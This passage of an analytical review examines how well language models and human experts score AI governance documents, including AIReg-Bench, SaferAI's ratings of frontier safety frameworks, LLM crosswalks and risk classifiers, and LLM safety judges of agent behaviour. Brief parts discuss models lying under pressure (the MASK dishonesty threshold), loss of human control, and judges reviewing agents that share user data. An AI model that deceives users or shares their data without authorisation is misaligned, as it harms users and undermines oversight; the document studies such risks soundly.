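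### Newer models and real documents

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have published AIReg-Bench results for a 2026 model. The nearest evidence is *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), which tested eight systems on 110 questions about the AI Act. GPT-5.5, with a tool that retrieved five relevant excerpts for each question, met 95% of the experts' criteria and answered 89% of the questions fully correctly. Newer models can evidently explain the Act well, but the study didn't test whether they can judge a document's compliance with it.

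The contest also tested an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, which marked each answer against up to five specific criteria. A human reviewer checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with all of them. This is encouraging, but a judge with a 6% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing such a check. The reviewer was checking verdicts the judge had already given, which can cause anchoring, and 15 of the 50 concerned tone. The task was also narrower, since there is less room to disagree about whether an answer mentions data protection law than about how likely a system is to comply.

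Specialised tools have not been reliably better than general models. Marino and colleagues tested two versions of Saul, an open model trained on legal text, and both had a lower kappa than o3 mini. In Virgolin and colleagues' contest, only two of the five purpose-built assistants consistently beat the general-purpose systems.

There is still no comparable test on real AI Act documentation. Marino and colleagues have asked companies to publish anonymised examples, but a change in the law may delay this. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, reports that amendments published in July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations for many systems to 2027 and 2028. This gives providers less reason to finish their documentation soon. The amendments also widen the legal basis for using some personal data to detect bias, a subject that Article 10 covers. The benchmark's labels reflect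 the law as of September 2025, so some may need checking.

The benchmark's results also don't describe the compliance tools that a small company would find online. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 popular ones in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Eight were questionnaires and only two used AI. A questionnaire's verdict depends on how users describe their own systems, and Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these tools could create a "false sense of compliance".

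### Ninety controls in three invented organisations

In a master's thesis at the University of Washington, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Bhaladhare (2026) tested a model on files of evidence instead of single excerpts. The thesis used three invented organisations that use AI. One has an HR chatbot and patchy governance, another has an internal helpdesk assistant whose documents each contain one gap, and the third is a bank with strong controls on its financial advisory tool. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, judged each organisation against 30 controls, which are requirements drawn from security and AI management standards. It scored each control from 0, for no evidence, to 5, for a control that is automated and continuously improved. Two human assessors scored the same 90 cases without seeing the model's scores.

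The two assessors gave the same score on 65 of the 90 controls (72.2%), and the model agreed with their consensus on 73 (81.1%). Bhaladhare writes that this "compares favorably", but the model faced an easier test. The consensus is the average of the assessors' scores, and the model counted as agreeing if it came within half a point of it. If one assessor gave a 2 and the other a 3, they disagreed, but the model counted as agreeing whether it answered 2 or 3.

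The assessors were more than one point apart on only two controls, so by the test applied to the model, each of them agreed with the consensus on 88 of 90, or 98%. That figure is inflated because each assessor's own score makes up half of the consensus average. Still, it shows that the 81.1% and the 72.2% can't be compared.

The assessors' scores were not fully independent either, because both assessors could see the range that Bhaladhare expected for each control. This probably brought their scores closer together. The thesis lists the file containing these ranges among the evidence for all controls, so the model may have seen them too.

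The thesis also contains two versions of the model's scores. In the log for the bank, four controls score 1 and another scores 3, but the comparison with the assessors uses a 4 for all five. With the logged scores, agreement would be between 78% and 80%.

For two of the HR chatbot's controls, on privacy and on testing against attacks, the organisation claimed to have measures in place but provided no documents. The scoring scale reserves 1 for this situation, and the model gave both controls a 1, but both assessors gave them a 3. Bhaladhare treats this as a calibration problem in the model and suggests adding examples to its prompt in which specific, plausible claims of this kind receive a 3.

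By the written scale, however, the model was right. The target scores for these two groups of controls were 2 to 3, so the assessors may have been following the targets. Teaching the model to agree with the assessors would raise its agreement score by making it more lenient towards undocumented claims, which an auditor has particular reason to doubt.

The study also includes some of the omissions that AIReg-Bench lacks. Seven of the HR chatbot's controls had no evidence, and the model gave each a 0. The helpdesk's documents, with their single gaps, were a harder test because a missing paragraph is much harder to notice than a missing file. On eight of the helpdesk's 30 controls, the assessors agreed with each other but not with the model, which scored five higher than they did and three lower. One of the five was the privacy control, for which Bhaladhare had deliberately submitted the wrong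 kind of document. The model found some relevant language in it and gave a 3, while both assessors gave a 2.

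## Frontier AI safety frameworks scored by human experts

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy for managing the severe risks its most capable models pose, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. A typical framework names the capability levels that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company will add if a model reaches them. Some companies also promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the safeguards aren't ready. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish such frameworks. Twelve had done so by the end of 2025, and six others had not kept the promise.

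### Voluntary promises with legal force

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. One choice the state faces as it puts the law into effect is how detailed the frameworks should be.

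SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describe what these two states require. The table shows the legal position as of early December 2026.

| Law or code | Status | Role of the framework or audit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a framework and risk fines for breaking it |
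| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large developers must have annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025 | Companies that sign must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

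The EU Code and California's SB 53 give companies different incentives, because a vague framework may fail to meet the EU Code's criteria but can protect a company under SB 53. A company that wrote "we will notify the authorities" in its framework would break its commitment by staying silent, but not if it had written "we may notify the authorities".

### How SaferAI scored 780 pairs

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and published all 780 scores, each with their reasons, suggestions for improvement and any relevant quotations from the framework.

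The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what it does to reduce risk, and who makes and checks the decisions. They come from a standard that adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Three of the paper's six authors helped write that standard, and they call the criteria aspirational.

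Scores follow a seven-level scale. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one. The top levels are 75%, 90% and 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers wanted to separate a brief mention from no mention. Between 25% and 75%, a one-level disagreement changes the score by 25 points.

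One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them "until disagreements were minimal". Their account of the method includes neither an agreement statistic nor the number of scores the review changed.

This process probably removed many mistakes, but the reviewers saw each existing score and the reasons for it, which may have anchored their own judgments. With little extra work, the team could measure how closely experts agree by having two researchers rescore a random sample of pairs without seeing the published scores.

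Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. No company exceeded 50% in any dimension. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

A rough calculation shows which differences between companies are large enough to trust. Suppose a second researcher's score on each criterion would typically differ from the first's by 15 points, as often upwards as downwards. Over 65 criteria of equal weight, most of these differences would cancel, and a company's total would typically change by 15/√65, or about 2 points. The criteria have unequal weights, so the change would be somewhat larger. The gap between Anthropic and the median is much too big to be explained by such disagreement between researchers. But Anthropic's 34% and OpenAI's 33% are effectively tied, as are Meta's 21%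 and Google DeepMind's 20%.

A consistently strict or lenient researcher would have little effect on how companies rank within a dimension, because the same person gave all the first scores in it. Comparisons between governance and the other dimensions are less reliable.

Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best framework on every criterion. They treat it as evidence that companies could do much better now. The conclusion is reasonable, but the figure is probably a little high, because taking the highest of 12 scores tends to favor scores that were generous. Also, 16 of the 65 best scores belong to companies outside the five leading developers, and these companies may face less pressure to do what they promise.

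### From quotation to score

The published reasons allow readers to check individual judgements. The table shows three criteria, with two companies for each.

| Criterion | Company | Wording in the framework | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involves external auditors | Google DeepMind | "external evaluations, and post-market monitoring as appropriate" | 10% |
| | G42 | "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework" | 90% |
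| Shares evaluation results | Google DeepMind | "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" | 50% |
| | xAI | "we may publish the following types of information" | 25% |
| Puts development on hold if safeguards fall short | Google DeepMind | Deployment "only after the appropriate governance function" approves the safety case | 10% |
| | xAI | "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | 50% |

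The audit scores are the easiest to defend. Google DeepMind's framework mentions outside experts "as needed" and external evaluations "as appropriate". The scorers called this tentative and found no mention of an independent review. The company could keep to that wording without ever inviting anyone in. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to an audit every year, so an outsider could tell whether it had kept its promise. (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which the paper discloses.)

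The criterion for sharing results is that companies notify the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold and make their assessments public. xAI thoroughly lists what it might release, but the scorers marked it down because "may publish" makes the whole list optional. Google DeepMind describes what it aims to tell governments and adds that it "may also consider" telling other organisations. The scorers gave it 50%, 25 points more than xAI, while noting that it keeps discretion over the content and doesn't commit to publishing. That gap seems large, since "aim to" is hardly firmer than "may".

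The scores for putting development on hold are the most debatable. The scorers objected that Google DeepMind does not clearly commit to stopping development and requires review only for external deployment. However, one sentence they quote also covers large-scale internal deployment, and its "only after" sets a firm condition. The weakness is that an unnamed body decides whether the condition is met.

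xAI doesn't set a threshold for stopping development either. It got 50% largely because it has numerical limits for deployment, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But its framework also allows for cases in which the expected benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". That exception could defeat the limit. The scorers noticed it and asked for thresholds to govern it, but they still gave xAI five times Google DeepMind's score.

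This criterion counts for 3.25% of the total, so raising Google DeepMind's score on it from 10% to 50% would add 1.3 points to its overall score and probably put it ahead of Meta.

### How much a "may" costs

As a rule, Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" lower than "we will", but they set no fixed deduction. xAI's incident response plan is hedged throughout with "may" and "if we determine it is warranted", yet it scored 50%, while its equally hedged list of publications scored 25%. Google DeepMind's brief reference to outside experts scored 10%.

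Detail probably explains much of the variation. xAI's incident plan sets out specific steps, while Google DeepMind's reference to outside experts is only a few words long. A single score therefore combines how firmly a company commits with how much it describes. A detailed plan that the company may ignore can get the same 50% as a firm promise that lacks detail. An auditor would want to distinguish these cases, and separate scores for commitment and detail would make that possible.

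Comparing versions of the same company's framework shows the effect of wording more clearly, because the company and the subject stay the same. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" of an imminent threat. By August, the wording was "we may notify". Google DeepMind changed a statement that its safety case "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues lowered the related scores in both cases, but they don't report by how much. Other details also changed, so even the size of the drop would not isolate the effect of "may".

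Other clauses keep the main promise firm but make it depend on competitors. In the version SaferAI scored, Anthropic's framework allows weaker safeguards if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without them. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Readers can find these conditions in the text, but they need to know what other companies have released to tell whether the conditions apply.

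Companies have some good reasons to keep their frameworks flexible. Nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best for future models, so a rigid rule could force a company to use a poor one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals are less strict. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but they consider it a bigger problem when regulators and the public rely on the same document to hold the company to account.

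A framework could still be flexible, though, if it let the company depart from a rule but required it to publish an explanation each time. When Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, it explained its reasoning at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with xAI and Google DeepMind, which made changes without clearly justifying them.

### Presence, not quality

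Stelling and colleagues state that they assess the presence of commitments, not their quality. A company can score well for setting capability thresholds even if the thresholds are too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It can also score well for promising an external audit even if the auditor it then chooses lacks the necessary expertise.

xAI's limit on dishonesty is a good example. The company tests its models on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model lies under pressure, and will deploy a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time. The scorers praised the limit's clarity and counted it towards the 50% for putting development on hold. They also criticised xAI for not explaining why this result would indicate a low risk of losing control. But the hold criterion asks whether a company has a rule for stopping, so a limit of 49% dishonesty earns credit there much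 as a limit of 1% would.

The line between presence and quality is less clear than the statement suggests, because the scale reserves 75% for an approach that "demonstrates expertise" and 90% for one that shows "mastery". Several criteria also require proof that safeguards are sufficient. The scores are best read as a measure of how fully and firmly a framework describes what the standard requires, and they don't show whether the company's plans would work.

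The published reasons for the scores also contain some mistakes. The summary of NVIDIA's framework lists "robust risk modeling methodology" as a strength and "lacking risk modeling" as a weakness. The summary of Google DeepMind's framework praises three named safety councils, although the paper reports elsewhere that the current version no longer names them. These mistakes look like leftovers from earlier drafts or versions. They don't prove that any score is wrong, but researchers should check the text before using it to train a compliance judge.

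### The same companies in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms, governance and safety frameworks. Seven experts read evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, choosing their own weights. The institute published the averages. Five of the companies are also in SaferAI's assessment.

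| Company | SaferAI, overall | Index, safety frameworks | Index, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two assessments rank the companies' safety frameworks almost identically. Of the ten possible pairs of companies, they order only Meta and Google DeepMind differently, which SaferAI scored almost equally. This is some evidence that the broad order doesn't depend on one team's judgement, but it is weakened by the fact that the two assessments may not be fully independent, since the index's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't calculate how closely the seven experts agreed.

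Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement over Meta to what each rating covers. They rated only the frameworks, and Meta's has firmer commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. Other ratings also give credit for published safety research and model documentation, where Google DeepMind does better. AI Lab Watch, a third scorecard, which has a broad scope, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

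That explains the overall grades better than the grades for safety frameworks, which cover much the same ground as SaferAI's. Timing may matter more for the framework grades. The institute reports that all five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so the panel was probably judging newer texts. For example, SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic has since replaced with version 3.

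The absolute scores are harder to compare than the rankings. A B- from the panel is not necessarily better than 34% from SaferAI, because SaferAI measures companies against practices that other industries developed over decades, and there is no published conversion between the two scales. The institute also gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks although neither has published one, and it explains that these grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. SaferAI scores only frameworks, so it could not have scored either company.

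The two assessments also treat the same facts differently. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group with a clear role. The institute's main recommendation is to remove the power of OpenAI's leaders to override that group. SaferAI also noted this power, but under a separate criterion on challenging management, where it gave OpenAI 50%.

A weighted average can hide an important change, such as the loss of a commitment to pause. The institute criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. In SaferAI's system, Anthropic scored 50% for its pause policy. If the new version reduced that score to zero and changed nothing else, Anthropic's total would fall by only about 1.6 points. Many readers would consider the loss of that promise more serious than a 1.6-point drop, so the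 individual scores are often more useful than the total.

### Adequacy, standards and compliance

People who ask whether a framework is "good enough" may mean any of three reviews. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and its implementation control the risks. SaferAI's assessment is a third kind, which compares the framework's text with a chosen standard.

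| Question | What the reviewer compares | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework meet a given standard? | The text and the standard | The framework and the standard's criteria |
| Is the framework adequate? | The company's safeguards and the risks | Evidence about threats and how well the safeguards work |
| Does the company follow it? | The company's conduct and its framework | Internal records, interviews and technical systems |

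Whether a company follows its safety framework is a separate question from whether the framework meets a standard. xAI could follow its limit on dishonesty exactly, and the limit could still be too weak. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual documentation, even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. When a company weakens a promise, its score against a standard should fall, but the framework becomes easier to follow.

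SB 53's fines are about compliance, while the EU Code sets criteria that the framework itself has to meet. An instruction to hire "external safety auditors" could mean any of the three reviews, so how useful the federal deadline is depends on what the auditors have to check.

Anthropic and G42 had committed to third-party compliance reviews by 2025. Anthropic limited its reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that staff wrote a required risk report and sent it to the right people, without judging whether the report's conclusions were correct.

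Homewood and colleagues describe reviews that vary widely in depth. In the lightest version, an accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't delay any release for the result. That would tell outsiders very little. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts examine internal records and systems every year. They first turn the framework into a list of specific things the company must do, called controls, and check each one. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

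Thorough reviews take up managers' time and may show reviewers information that would help someone steal a model. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to get into Capital One's customer data. They recommend logging which files reviewers open and limiting what each reviewer can see. They also expect reviews to do more than catch violations, because people tend to work more carefully when they expect an audit, and staff sometimes tell an outsider about problems they haven't reported to management.

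Discretionary wording limits what even the most thorough review can check. A reviewer can test "we will commission an annual audit" by asking to see the audit. "We may involve external experts as appropriate" gives the reviewer almost nothing to test, because the company complies whether or not it involves anyone. The reviewer could at most ask who decided that outside experts weren't needed and whether that person recorded a reason.

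## Language models comparing and classifying AI governance documents

SaferAI's team scored 12 company frameworks by hand. Governments, standards bodies and companies have published far more documents about AI than a small team can study that closely, so some institutions now use language models for the first reading. These institutions ask the models easier questions than an auditor would, such as how similar two documents are or which risks a document covers.

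### Comparing ten documents by activity

A crosswalk compares two documents under a shared list of headings to show where they overlap. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) describes a four-step procedure for automating this, developed at the Japan AI Safety Institute. The shared headings are 15 activities, such as testing models for safety, protecting personal data and sharing information about incidents.

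1. A model extracts activities from each document. An activity is something a specific actor does, backed by a quotation.
2. The model assigns each activity to exactly one of the 15 headings.
3. For each heading, a model summarises what each document contains and describes the differences.
4. It scores the similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). If either document has no activity under the heading, the score must be 0.

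Semitsu and colleagues compared the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with nine other documents, including two White House policies, South Korea's AI law and a French strategic review. ChatGPT-5.2 did the first two steps of the comparison once. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, did the rest: Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Next, Gemma 3, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron Nano 3. Each of the five gave 135 scores, one for each activity in each pair of documents.

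The paper measures disagreement between models in two ways. The standard deviation of the five scores for one activity in one pair shows which subjects the models disagree about. The mean absolute difference, which is the average size of the gap between two models' scores across the 135 cases, shows which models disagree with each other. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 were far apart, and Nemotron tended to differ from all the others.

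The models disagreed widely about authenticating AI-generated content, for example with watermarks. Semitsu and colleagues suggest that the concept may be ambiguous or contested. A simpler cause could also be that some models ignored a scoring rule. All five models received the same extracted activities and should have given a 0 whenever one document had none under that heading. Models that ignored this rule would disagree with those that followed it, however clear the concept was. An ordinary program could apply the rule instead.

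### Three experts and a program that always answers 2

Three AI safety researchers scored two of the nine pairs, the UK agenda with the White House's 2023 executive order on AI and the UK agenda with its 2025 action plan. The paper prints all 90 of their scores, so their agreement can be calculated. The alpha in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with squared distances.

| | 2023 order | 2025 action plan |
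|---|---|---|
| Activities all three scored the same | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Average gap between two experts | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Alpha | 0.76 | 0.52 |

Semitsu and colleagues call this agreement high. Most scores differed by no more than a point, but alpha for the two pairs together is 0.65, no higher than for the annotators in AIReg-Bench. The experts may also have treated missing content differently. The first expert gave a 0 to six activities that both of the others gave at least a 1.

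The models' scores differed from the experts' by 1 to 2 points on average, while two experts' scores differed from each other by 0.78. A program that gave every activity a 2 without reading anything would have been 1.1 points away from the experts, and at best the models did only slightly better.

The paper also states that experts varied less than models, because a model's average distance from the experts changed by only about 0.3 from one expert to another. That figure doesn't measure agreement between experts, since two experts can be equally far from a model and still disagree with each other, as these three often did.

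Semitsu and colleagues attribute the gap between models and experts partly to the prompt, which had no worked examples or detailed scoring guide. All five models are also weaker than the best current ones. Better prompts and models might close much of the gap. The paper reports only absolute differences, so readers can't tell whether the models scored too high or too low. A consistent bias would be easier to correct.

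### Errors the experts could not see

A single model extracted the activities, and Semitsu and colleagues then held them fixed, so the experiment doesn't measure extraction mistakes. If ChatGPT-5.2 overlooked a section on incident reporting, all five models would compare the documents as if that section didn't exist and would agree on a wrong answer.

Assigning each activity to a single heading can also separate similar activities. The UK institute's hiring of technical experts and its partnerships with researchers went under human capital and education, which the taxonomy describes in terms of digital literacy. The crosswalk would miss the similarity to another document's research partnerships if those went under safety science, as they might.

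The experts worked from the extracted activities and model-written summaries, so they were likely to miss the same omissions. The summaries may also have anchored their scores. Their agreement shows that they interpreted this material similarly, and three people reading the original documents might agree less.

As with the matchers in the first section, even a perfect similarity score would not show whether a policy meets a requirement. Two documents that both promise only to "consider" external audits would score 5. Semitsu and colleagues state that their goal is not to evaluate or rank policies.

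Their prompts also ask the model to rate how strongly a document supports each activity, which is closer to an auditor's question. The scale runs from 1 for opposition to 5 for strong support. A document with no activity under a heading gets a 0, so it scores lower than one that openly opposes the activity. The experts did not check these ratings.

### Sorting a thousand documents by risk

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a language model to classify documents one at a time. The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations and standards that deal directly with AI, most of them from the US federal government. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The team chose Claude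 Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify over 950 documents, a total that had passed 1,000 by April 2026.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the current scale and applies the results to 684 federal documents. For each of 24 risks, a document scores 1 if it doesn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentions it briefly, and 3 if it explicitly describes measures against it. A 3 comes closer to showing that a document contains real commitments, but it doesn't show that the measures are sufficient.

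Neither Hung and colleagues nor CSET's summary of the pilot reports how often the model agreed with the reviewers, so neither shows how much better Claude Sonnet 4.5 was than the other four models. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes the method as evaluated for reliability but says a systematic validation study is still under way. Meanwhile, the team spot-checks for mistakes and corrects them.

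Six documents are also too few to test most of the labels. In Hung and colleagues' data, the average document covers about four of the 24 risks. Six documents would contain about 23 examples of a covered risk, and only seven with a score of 3. A model that found no risks in any of them would be right about 84% of the time. Some risks would probably not appear. The model found multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, in nine of the 684 documents. To check this label, the team could read all nine and a sample of the documents in which the model didn't find these risks.

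Some errors may not come from the model. In the appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper, the definition printed for fraud and scams is about cyber weapons and mass harm, while the one for cyberattacks and weapons is about cheating and fraud. If the documents were counted using these definitions, the figures for the two risks are swapped. The paper highlights that only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, although experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to it. If those documents are really about weapons, the low figure is much less surprising.

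### Coverage that isn't there

The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its classifications overstate what documents cover "when governance-related language is present". This is a serious problem for an archive of laws and standards, because nearly every document in it contains such language.

The risk called "governance failure", meaning that oversight is inadequate or can't keep pace with AI, is especially vulnerable to over-attribution. A bill that sets up a review board and requires quarterly reports uses plenty of governance language, but under the project's rules it covers this risk only if it describes how such oversight might fail. A newsletter's summary of the April update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, reports that broad terms such as "risk management" tend to trigger the label. Over-attribution could be part of the reason governance failure is among the most covered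 risks in every version of the results.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), a separate project, shows how large the effect can be. Jaworski and Sutton had Gemini 3 Flash label passages about AI in the annual reports of UK-listed companies, and they checked 474 passages by hand. The counts below follow from their published precision and recall.

| Label | Passages that deserved it | Passages the model gave it to | False labels |
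|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses AI | 147 | about 250 | about 108 |
| AI poses a risk | 101 | about 120 | about 22 |
| Names or relies on an AI supplier | 33 | about 45 | about 15 |
| AI has caused harm | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The model missed very few passages but added many false labels, partly because Jaworski and Sutton kept any label that the model gave a confidence of at least 0.2. A higher cut-off might have removed some of these errors. The true number of false labels could also be larger. There was only one annotator, and whenever that person disagreed with the model, someone reviewed the case again with both answers available. The reviewer may therefore have accepted some doubtful labels.

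Error rates like these could change the MIT project's results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found governance failure in 39% of the 684 federal documents. If it made mistakes as often as Gemini did when labelling risks, the correction from the first section would put the true share at about 36%. With Gemini's error rates for companies' use of AI, the corrected share would be about 10%, and governance failure would no longer be one of the leading risks. The tasks differ, so neither figure estimates the real share, but they show why researchers need error rates for each label before ranking risks by coverage.

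Harm was Jaworski and Sutton's least reliable label, so they read every passage the model had marked as harm. Only seven of the 9,821 reports described any. They also rated how specific each disclosure was. In 2025, 41% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4% did so substantively, with a specific mechanism and concrete controls or targets.

### Where a model matched human coders

The MIT group has published agreement figures for a different set of documents. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to find statements in which 200 of the world's largest companies acknowledge AI risks. Human coders independently labelled 500 passages.

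| | Model and a human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage acknowledge any AI risk? (kappa) | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Which risks does it acknowledge? (Jaccard similarity) | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.48 to 0.64 |

Each range covers the different pairings of coders. Jaccard similarity is the number of labels two coders share divided by the number used by at least one of them. The model labeled one passage from Intel with discrimination and fraud. A person might reasonably add disinformation, since the passage also mentions misinformation, and the similarity would then be 2/3, or 0.67.

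This is good evidence that a model can sort short passages about as consistently as people can. The comparison is also fairer than some in earlier sections, because it measures the model against individual coders instead of their combined verdict. But kappa doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 found too many risks or too few. The coders also had an easier question to answer than an auditor would, since a company can acknowledge a risk without promising to do anything about it.

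In Saeri and colleagues' study, a person made the final decision for each company and risk, using the quotations the model had found and the original documents. This review should catch many false labels, but it is less likely to catch a risk that the model missed, because the reviewer started from the model's classifications.

### Averages and votes

Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote, because a single model may have its own bias. Whether this works depends on the direction of the models' errors. Suppose an expert gives an activity a 2 and five models score it in one of these two ways.

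| Models' scores | Standard deviation | Average error of the five models | Error of their average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3, 4, 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Averaging the models' scores can't do worse than the typical model, but it does no better if every model scores too high. The second group also looks more reliable because its standard deviation is much lower. A researcher who used disagreement to decide which scores to check would check the first group instead of the second.

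Voting can make a shared bias worse. The lenient judge in the first section passed 57% of the requirements that a policy failed to meet. The table shows what would happen if five judges with independent errors voted.

| One judge's chance of passing a gap | Majority of five passes it | All five pass it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 32% | 1% |
| 57% | 62% | 6% |

If each judge is wrong more than half the time, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single judge. Requiring all five to agree would work much better if the judges' errors were independent, although it would cut the share of satisfied requirements that pass from 97% to 87%. But real judges' errors are not independent. The 14 models that Jain and colleagues combined tended to be lenient on the same items, so even their stricter voting rule caught far less than independent judges would have.

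The evidence on whether models err in the same direction is mixed. The ten models in AIReg-Bench erred in both directions, so averaging their scores would leave a bias of +0.14 points, smaller than that of most individual models. Over-attribution looks more like a shared error, since the MIT team found it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Jaworski and Sutton found a similar pattern with Gemini 3 Flash. The two projects used different documents and prompts, so this is only suggestive. If both models add labels for the same reason, a vote between them would keep many of the false ones.

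Researchers who suspect a shared bias would do better to have experts label a sample of documents, then measure each model's errors and their direction. The sample should include cases on which all the models agree, because shared errors are hardest to notice there.

None of these projects tested a model on AI companies' safety frameworks and compared its scores with experts', and there may be no such study from 2026. SaferAI's 780 published scores would make one fairly easy to run. Researchers could give several models the same frameworks and criteria and check whether the models all score the same kinds of passages too generously, such as a detailed plan that a company "may" follow. They would also need some new expert scores, because SaferAI's may be in recent models' training data.

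## Rewording the rule: do verdicts stay the same?

An auditor might give an LLM judge a requirement as the text of the law, a checklist that summarises it, a translation, or rules that another model extracted from it. If these all mean the same thing, the verdict shouldn't depend on which one the auditor used. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests whether it does.

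Their judges assessed records of what AI agents had done, such as sharing a user's data or publishing a blog post, rather than corporate documents. They classified the behaviour as safe or unsafe under a written set of rules. (The researchers call these rules a "policy", but they serve as the requirement.) The study still bears on document review because the researchers kept each record the same and varied only the wording of the rules. This is a different test from padding the judged document with approved phrases.

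### When a verdict should change

Weng and colleagues expect three things of a judge.

- Rules that mean the same should produce the same verdict.
- More lenient rules should turn some "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones, in proportion to how much the rules changed.
- Any remaining instability should be in cases that people also find hard.

A judge that ignored the rules entirely would pass a test of equivalent wordings, so the researchers needed the test of leniency as well.

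The paper's basic rules list six grounds for calling an agent unsafe, including helping with illegal activity and sharing user data without authorisation. A language model that was not among the judges rewrote the rules in five ways. The table shows the paper's example rewordings of the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

| Change | Rewritten clause | Meant to keep the meaning? |
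|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." | Yes |
| Synonyms | "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." | Yes |
| Exception first | Sharing is acceptable once authorisation has been verified; otherwise it is a violation | Yes |
| Weaker duty | "The agent should avoid sharing private information without reasonable indication of authorization." | No |
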